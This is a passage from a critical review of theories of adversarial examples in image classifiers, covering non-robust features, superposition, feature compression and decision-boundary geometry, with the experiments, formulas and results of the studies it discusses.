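where $\tilde f$ is the copies' average answer and $JS$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly react, so the error is specific to the attacked network. At a score of 1, the perturbation changes their answer as much as swapping the image for a real one from the target class would.

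On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful PGD attacks scored below 0.1 at 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit. Almost all standard attacks at that limit therefore use patterns that the copies share, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. But PGD at 3/255 already fooled the network on more than 96% of the images, so bugs still matter at smaller sizes. On an adversarially trained network, the share scoring below 0.1 was 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

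The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly, gave some protection against bugs. At 3/255, it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But it left the non-robust features as fragile as before. The average L2 perturbation needed to reverse these shared patterns was 0.38 both with and without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

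The score counts anything that fools all the copies as a pattern in the data, even if the cause is a flaw that the design or training method produces in every copy. Crawford and colleagues support their interpretation with an experiment like Nakkiran's. A new network trained on ordinary perturbed images reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels, but one trained on non-transferring images learned almost nothing (11.3% and 7.8%). Random cropping, rotation and colour changes also undid most of the non-transferring attacks, while 95% of the ordinary ones survived.

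### Do the patterns help with other kinds of learning?

Li and colleagues object that a pattern can predict labels while giving a network little information about the image. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a classifier will associate it with a class. They argue that a real feature should also help networks trained in other ways.

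Li and colleagues used robust and ordinary networks to rebuild images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and then trained new networks on these images without labels. One network learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, another to fill in hidden parts, and a third to remove noise. A simple classifier then predicted the class from what each network had learned, and its accuracy was divided by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

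They also found that perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks that learned in different ways, even when their designs were the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This narrows the theory more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the patterns do predict labels on new photographs, unlike a planted backdoor. A network trained without labels has little reason to learn a faint pattern that only helps tell classes apart, especially when the visible object fills most of the picture. But the transfer result does show that the patterns networks share depend on the task as well as the data. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that they didn't hold the dataset solely responsible. Whether a pattern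 that predicts so well counts as a real property of deer or cats is partly a philosophical question, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats it as one.

### Patterns that people recognise after all

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and a single perturbation does look like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the noise was hiding something. They attacked each of 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations:

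$$V(x) = \frac{1}{270 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x + N_{ij}).$$

$V_i$ is the perturbation from network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is the added noise. The parts of the perturbations that are specific to one network tend to cancel out, leaving the parts that many networks share.

The averaged perturbations showed recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the perturbation, amplified to make it visible, picked the original photograph's class from a list of 20 with an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations classified 56.0% of the averaged ones correctly, compared with 5.5% of those from a single network.

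These shapes also cause much of the drop in accuracy. With every pixel changed by about 5/255, the averaged perturbations reduced the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation covering the object, accuracy was 32% to 37%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the part covering the background, accuracy was 61% to 69%, although the background was larger.

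In these untargeted attacks, the shape is usually a negative of the object, so adding it lowers the contrast of the object's identifying features. Targeted attacks add features of the new class. A hen perturbed towards "cock" got a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" got orange fur and stronger stripes. This effect was subtler, and Menn and colleagues saw it mainly between related classes. For a change such as car to snake, different networks produced different alterations, which cancelled out in the average.

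So the patterns are less unfamiliar to people than they look. People differ from networks here partly in sensitivity. People can recognise the shark once someone removes the noise and turns up the contrast, but they don't rely on such a faint version of it. This fits the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured when people had to choose between two perturbed pictures.

Menn and colleagues also suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from labels that look wrong. This version of the leakage argument works better for random labels than for next-class labels, where the clearly visible cat contradicts any faint trace of a deer. The people in their study judged only untargeted perturbations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues trained on targeted ones. Averaging perturbations across networks also removes whatever is specific to a single network, including bugs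 like Nakkiran's, so the study does not show how much of any one perturbation a person could learn to recognise.

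## The explanation from compressed and overlapping features

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Other researchers look at how a network compresses what it has learned. A layer has a fixed number of units, but it may have to represent far more properties of an image than it has units. If it represents them all, their representations overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap.

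### Three features in two dimensions

In this line of research, a feature is a property that the network tracks, such as "furry" or "has wheels". Researchers usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with two units has a two-dimensional space, so it can hold two features at right angles without interference. A third feature has to overlap with the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It usually works because most features are absent from most images, so they seldom interfere with each other.

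The most even arrangement puts three features 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each.

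Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 1, the other two are absent, and the network detects feature 1 whenever the reading for feature 1 is above 0.6. An attacker who adds 0.5 of each of the other two features lowers the reading to $1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The network no longer detects feature 1, even though its strength is still 1. If the three features had been at right angles in a larger layer, the reading would have stayed at 1.

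The attacker gains much more when many features overlap. Suppose 100 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with the target, and the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.05. Changing only the target feature moves its reading by 0.05. Changing only one of the other features moves it by 0.005, but changing all 100, with signs chosen to match the overlaps, moves it by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of sum, but with small changes adding up over pixels instead of features.

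*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks and found that they became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension. It left open how much superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Networks with a controlled amount of overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could recompute the correct label after every attack. Each input lists evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and computes the class scores from them. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

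Let $W_e$ be the matrix that squeezes the input, and $w_c$ the direction in which the network reads class $c$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of a target class $t$ over the original class $s$ by $\delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. For a given L2 length, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters the small layer along nearly the same direction in which the network reads that class. The attacker should therefore change the evidence for each class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, which depends on how class $c$ overlaps with classes $t$ and $s$.

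For example, let class 1 have the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 the direction $(0, 1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, its dot product with $w_2 - w_1$ is zero, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the dot product is $-\sqrt2$, and the best attack removes 1.41 units of evidence for class 3 for every unit it adds for class 2. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack. Stevinson and colleagues see this as a refinement of work such as *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which links fragility to compressed weights that amplify some directions far more than others.

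PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between them, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence for the superposition explanation than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. PGD follows gradients, so the two should roughly agree even without superposition.

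The experiments that change the amount of overlap are more informative. When $m = k$, the network put the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 fell steeply:

| Size of the small layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
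| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't be the main reason for the fall in robust accuracy, which was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. So crowding causes vulnerability in these small networks.

The same setup could explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and varied how evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred.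 When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. So networks trained on similar data could share weaknesses because the data limit which features can safely overlap.

### Overlap in image classifiers

Each class has a known direction in the last layer of a real image classifier, even though nobody has a complete list of the network's features. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer of $m$ units just before the class scores. They tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes' scores. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

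The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 2/255. The correlation is between the predicted and actual effects on the classes other than the original and the target.

| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
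| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is very narrow, but less well as it widens. The correlation also fell with width in ResNet-50, a different network design. Its clean accuracy was at least 94.5% at every width, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the trend.

But widening the layer hardly helped against the attack. The average overlap fell by a factor of five, yet the attack still fooled the network on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 80% for the narrowest layer. Accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images did rise, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. Overlap in the last layer doesn't seem to be the cause either, but earlier layers may also hold many overlapping features, and the experiment didn't change those.

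In another experiment, the researchers left out the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that ordinary training methods may create vulnerabilities in this way. However, the correlation measures the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds.

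The explanation of transfer also needs a test on images. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps from different random starts. Networks first trained on millions of other photographs reached almost 100% accuracy and arranged the ten classes differently each time. If overlap in the last layer governs transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these pretrained networks, but Stevinson and colleagues don't report those transfer rates. They claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

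### Cause or correlation?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks store more features when each one is rarer, so the researchers varied how often each feature appeared across 30 networks, from 100% of the time to 10%. As superposition increased, attacks with a tenth of the average input's length generally damaged the reconstruction more, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs.

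This intervention changes the data, which could also affect robustness in other ways. However, Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make attacks harder. The intervention and the experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of dimensions are together good evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in small networks.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. After adversarial training, the small networks had less superposition, and the average interference between features fell by about half. To look for the same effect in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis interpret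 as a sign of less superposition.

These results show what adversarial training does to a network, but they don't explain why the network becomes robust. For example, it may become robust because it ignores many fragile patterns, which would also leave it fewer features to store and so reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features. The one-step FGSM attack raised it only to 128. For real networks, the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is correlational. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

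### Robust networks can have more superposition

If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity. Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

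Adversarial training raised this number in some cases and lowered it in others. On simple tasks with two classes, $F$ rose by up to 100%, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. The smallest networks lost features and the largest gained them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features but the deeper ones gained many. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases.

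This may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found, because they used ImageNet, which has far more classes, and harder tasks seem to push networks towards fewer features. But it contradicts the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. The theory could still hold if the arrangement of the features matters more than their number. A network could store more features and still keep their overlaps from affecting its decisions. In Gorton and Lewis's experiments, some adversarially trained networks were indeed more robust than their level of superposition predicted.

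None of these studies reduced superposition throughout a large network and then measured the network's robustness. The closest experiment widened the last layer of the vision transformers, which made almost no difference to their robustness.

### Deciding from too little of the input

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that compression makes a network fragile in a different way, because the network bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had already derived fragility from a general hypothesis about compression. Gao and colleagues work out specific cases and prove that the network can be only $1/\sqrt d$ as robust as the best possible classifier, which gives each input the label of the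 nearest known example. Here $d$ is the number of input values.

In their main example, every input is a sum of $d$ fixed directions, each with a plus or minus sign:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_d a_d, \qquad z_i = \pm 1.$$

Each direction $a_i$ consists of $d$ random draws from a standard bell curve. There are $2^d$ possible inputs, and the correct label is the last sign, $z_d$. The network is linear, with any number of layers, and its output must equal $z_d$ exactly for every input. The proof for this case is short:

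1. A linear network's output is $w \cdot x$ for some list of weights $w$. It can equal $z_d$ for every combination of signs only if $w \cdot a_d = 1$ and $w \cdot a_i = 0$ for all the other directions.
2. The weights are therefore at right angles to $d - 1$ directions, which leaves only one direction, $q$, for them to point in.
3. The network sees only the part of $a_d$ that lies along $q$. Since $a_d$ is random and independent of the others, the length $r$ of this part is the size of a single draw from the bell curve. It averages 0.8, however large $d$ is.
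4. Moving the input by $r$ along $q$ brings the output to zero, and moving it slightly further changes the answer.
5. When $d$ is large, the nearest input with the other label is usually the one that differs only in the last sign. It is $2\|a_d\|$ away, or about $2\sqrt d$. The best classifier changes its answer halfway there, at a distance of about $\sqrt d$.

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $d = 3072$ and $\sqrt d$ is about 55.4. The best classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than about 55, while the linear network can be fooled by perturbations with an average length of 0.8, about one seventieth as long.

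This is almost the opposite of the problem with superposition. The linear network reads the last sign without interference from the other features, but avoiding that interference leaves it with such a small part of $a_d$ that it is fragile. On non-robust features, Gao and colleagues conclude that the fragile pattern along $q$ is part of the robust feature $a_d$, so removing it from the data would remove information that a robust classifier needs.

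However, the theorem doesn't show that a practical classifier could be as robust as the best classifier, because a direct search for the nearest example would have to go through $2^{3072}$ inputs.

### Is compression the root cause?

Gao and colleagues tested the theorem by training linear networks with $d = 12$. On average, an attack needed a perturbation 0.36 times as long as $a_d$, close to the predicted 0.33. But they had made the other 11 directions five times longer, and the averages cover only 18 of 50 training runs. In 30 runs the network didn't learn the training data perfectly, and in the other two its weights didn't point in the direction the theorem assumes. The experiment shows that the theorem describes networks that satisfy its assumptions, but it doesn't show that most networks satisfy them.

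For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues analyse small changes around a single input. They get the factor of $\sqrt d$ by treating the network's gradients and the difference between the classes as independent random directions. Such directions are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, so they are in effect assuming that the network responds to almost none of the difference between the classes. A theory of the root cause would need to explain why training produces such gradients.

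Their tests on real images are small and don't show a ratio near $1/\sqrt d$. For MNIST, they took five images of a 7 and covered part of the upper stroke until the network classified each image as a 1. They treated half the distance between the two versions as the limit on how robust the best classifier could be. The attacks needed 25% to 82% of that limit, whereas $1/\sqrt{784}$ is 3.6%. For four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound, whereas $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.26% for an image of the usual ImageNet size.

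The distance to another photograph probably also overstates how large a perturbation the best classifier could withstand. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed which animal people saw with perturbations less than a quarter as long as the typical distance between unrelated photographs. The network would look less fragile if its tolerance were compared with a shorter distance.

The theorem proves that compression can make an accurate network extremely fragile, but calling compression "the root cause" goes well beyond the theorem's assumptions. The University of Iowa (2026), where most of the team works, presented the result as evidence that deep networks are fundamentally limited on high-dimensional data. In a two-page summary for another conference, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The full paper acknowledges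 that the detailed analysis still has to be extended to more general data, network designs and training methods.

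## The explanation from the regions a network assigns to each class

A classifier gives a label to every possible input, but training checks those labels only at the training images. Several explanations of adversarial examples therefore concern how a network labels the rest of the input space, and how close those unchecked inputs are to real photographs.

### The data manifold

Researchers usually assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. A curved surface can fit the images with even fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate 10 to 20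 for a single class.

A small change to a photograph of a dog can keep it on this surface, for example by turning the dog's head slightly. Most small changes move it off the surface, because they add patterns that no camera would record. Training hardly restricts what a network does off the surface, because two networks that give the same outputs on every natural image have the same loss, even if they disagree about everything a short distance away. Which of them training produces depends on the starting weights, the network's design and the training method.

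### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed how this freedom can make an accurate classifier fragile. Suppose an image has only two values. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is always 0. One classifier answers "cat" when the first value is positive, so its boundary is a distance of 1 from every image. Another answers "cat" when

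$$x_1 + 10\,x_2 > 0 .$$

It gives every real image the same label as the first classifier, but its boundary is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, from each of them. Moving a cat from (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.1) changes its label to "dog", although the value that distinguishes cats from dogs hardly changes.

The second value doesn't have to be exactly constant. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data follow a bell curve in two directions, with a variance of 1 in the first and one millionth in the second. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

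In the two-class example from Ilyas and colleagues, the low-variance value was useful, so a classifier gained accuracy by relying on it. Here the second value may be useless. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that only makes the classifier worse. In their experiments with linear classifiers, overfitting caused the harmful tilt, and a stronger penalty on large weights reduced it.

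They also showed that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples, by constructing a linear classifier that has none. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, by which time people would change their answer too.

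The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data varies little. This would explain why perturbations against robust networks look more like real objects.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a picture for deep networks. Imagine a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with clusters of red and blue points on it. One might expect training to build vertical walls between the clusters. When the researchers trained a small network on such data, the boundary instead settled almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.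 They describe two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the manifold.
2. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow bumps that put each training image on the correct side.

An attacker then only has to move an image a short way off the sheet, instead of all the way to another cluster. This would explain why perturbations are so small and look like noise. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts.

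This picture also suggests another explanation for the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on labels that looked wrong. Suppose cat images lie just above the first network's boundary and dog images just below it. The researchers move each cat image below the boundary and relabel it "dog", and move each dog image above it and relabel it "cat". The old boundary separates the moved images correctly by their new labels, so a new network trained on them may learn a similar boundary, which would put normal cats on the "cat" side. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with non-robust features, which would correspond to directions off the manifold.

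To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They compared ordinary attacks with attacks restricted to the approximate manifold. The last column of the table gives the ratio to expect if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction and its scores changed linearly. This ratio is √(n/k), where n is the number of input dimensions and k is the number of manifold dimensions.

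| Images | Manifold dimensions | Input dimensions | Extra distance needed on the manifold | Expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The attack had to go further than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. The measurements therefore confirm that attacks leave the manifold, but they don't show that training turns gradients away from it. Almost any direction in such a large space leaves the manifold. The approximation is also coarse, because on CIFAR-10 the autoencoder's copies were further from the photographs than the attacked images were.

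Shamir and colleagues suggest that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply between classes. Newer measurements by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, fit this poorly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images, as expected, but also made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images.

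They also found that the distance grew slowly from one direction to the next. In the ordinary network, the perturbations were still hard to notice after 50 directions. If the only boundary were flat, every direction at right angles to the shortest path to it would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. The boundary around a typical image must therefore curve, or several boundaries must be close to the image. The training method affected these distances and curvatures much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

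### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of the argument for networks with two layers. The output is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

and its sign gives the class. All the data lie exactly in a flat subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, which leaves $\ell$ directions at right angles to the data. Training changes only the weights $w_i$, which start as random draws from a bell curve with variance $1/d$. The argument has three steps:

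1. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to the weights, so it changes them only within the subspace.
2. The part of each $w_i$ at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value.
3. This part has no effect on real images, but it affects the output as soon as an attacker moves an image out of the subspace.

If $k$ of the $m$ units are active for an image, the slope of the output at right angles to the data is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. With half the units active and 98 data directions out of 3,072, this lower bound is about 0.49. If the slope stayed the same, an output of 1 would reach zero within a distance of about 2.

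A second theorem guarantees that a perturbation changes the network's answer. The same direction works for every image in the subspace, though the length needed varies. The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight units in the CIFAR-10-sized example, far fewer than any practical network has. Melamed and colleagues regard this kind of condition as a limitation of their proof technique. It remains an open problem whether a similar theorem holds for curved manifolds.

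They also proved that starting with smaller weights and penalising large ones during training both help. With a learning rate η and a penalty λ, the untrained part shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 80,000 steps, it falls to about 2% of its starting size. Image networks usually train with such a penalty and are still easy to fool, so leftover random weights are unlikely to be the main cause. Real images also vary a little in nearly every direction, so training itself can tilt the boundary.

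### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that adversarial examples remain even when attackers are kept on the manifold, so undetermined behaviour off the manifold cannot be their only cause. To know the manifold exactly, they made a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, resized and rotated at random. A program called a decoder draws each image from a short code $z$ that lists these settings.

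An ordinary attack on these letters left the manifold almost at right angles. When the researchers searched for the closest real letter to an attacked image, they nearly always got the original back. They then attacked the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\text{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the change to the code, and $\eta$ limits its size. The results were proper letters, slightly turned or stretched, that the network misclassified. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

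As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell along with the error rate on normal test images. Ordinary attacks worked about as well as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for. Training the network on these errors made it more accurate on normal images.

They found the same pattern on handwritten characters and, less clearly, on pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold with image generators. The manifold explanation therefore applies to ordinary attacks but not to every adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the two spheres supports the same conclusion, because it never left the data's surface.

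### Measuring the region for each class

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the data's manifold to the network's own regions. For each class $c$, they consider every image to which the network gives a probability above 90%:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}.$$

They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They hypothesize that this manifold has so many dimensions that it passes close to almost every image, whatever the image shows.

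To sample the region for class $c$, they start from an image of random noise and run a gradient attack towards $c$, with no limit ε on the size of the change, until the network gives $c$ a probability above 90%. They repeat this up to a million times for each class.

They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

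$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$. The other measure compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of these distances is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. This method gives only a lower bound for large regions, because filling them densely enough would take exponentially many samples.

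| CIFAR-10, average over classes | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, had similarly large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

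Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On this view, the network confidently classifies exponentially many images as "cat" that no person would. However, no image can be both 90% cat and 90% dog, so the ten regions don't overlap and can't each fill the cube.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to assign each class a region with fewer dimensions, and several ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and people could recognise the animals in samples from these three classes.

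Even in the most robust networks, the regions with fewer dimensions had main directions that matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

### A formula for the distance

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

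$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the centre are two independent random values between 0 and 1, whose expected squared difference is 1/6. With $D = 3072$, this term falls from about 509 at $d = 20$ to 2 at $d = 3060$.

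The second term measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. In the paper's example, the radii are drawn evenly from 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. The second term rises from zero at $d = 20$ to about 11 at $d = 3060$, while the total falls from 509 to about 13. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the paper gives roughly 50 but the formula gives about 11, perhaps because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

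Either way, the result depends on the regions' size as well as their dimension. Halving the radii would make the total at $d = 3060$ about 169. If the radii were close to zero, the total would be 512 whatever the dimension. A squared distance of 13 corresponds to a distance of 3.6, about twice the longest perturbation that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. In this model, larger, higher-dimensional regions are closer to random points, but that doesn't imply that standard attacks will succeed.

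### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The real networks followed the predicted pattern. The squared distance from random noise to the sampled point in the class region was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. But the sampling method itself partly produces this agreement, because when a region is close to the starting noise, the search hardly changes the image and the samples stay as spread out as noise.

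A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about $3072/(1 + 3072/10^6)$, or 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. That network's samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of noise. Its participation ratio therefore confirms that the region comes close to almost any random image, but gives little information about the region's shape. Robust accuracy also depends on how far an image is from another class, so some correlation between it and the participation ratio is to be expected.

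When Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images instead of noise, the distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter but varied across networks in nearly the same way. This supports using noise to compare distances, but they don't report the dimensions of regions sampled from natural images.

The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are less confident by design. They typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's region but includes most of them in an ordinary network's region. For two combinations of network and class, the search never reached 90%. The ImageNet experiments used 80%, still above robust networks' usual confidence. A threshold matched to each network's confidence on real images would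 give a fairer comparison. An attacker also only needs to make a wrong class the most probable one, which can happen far below 90%.

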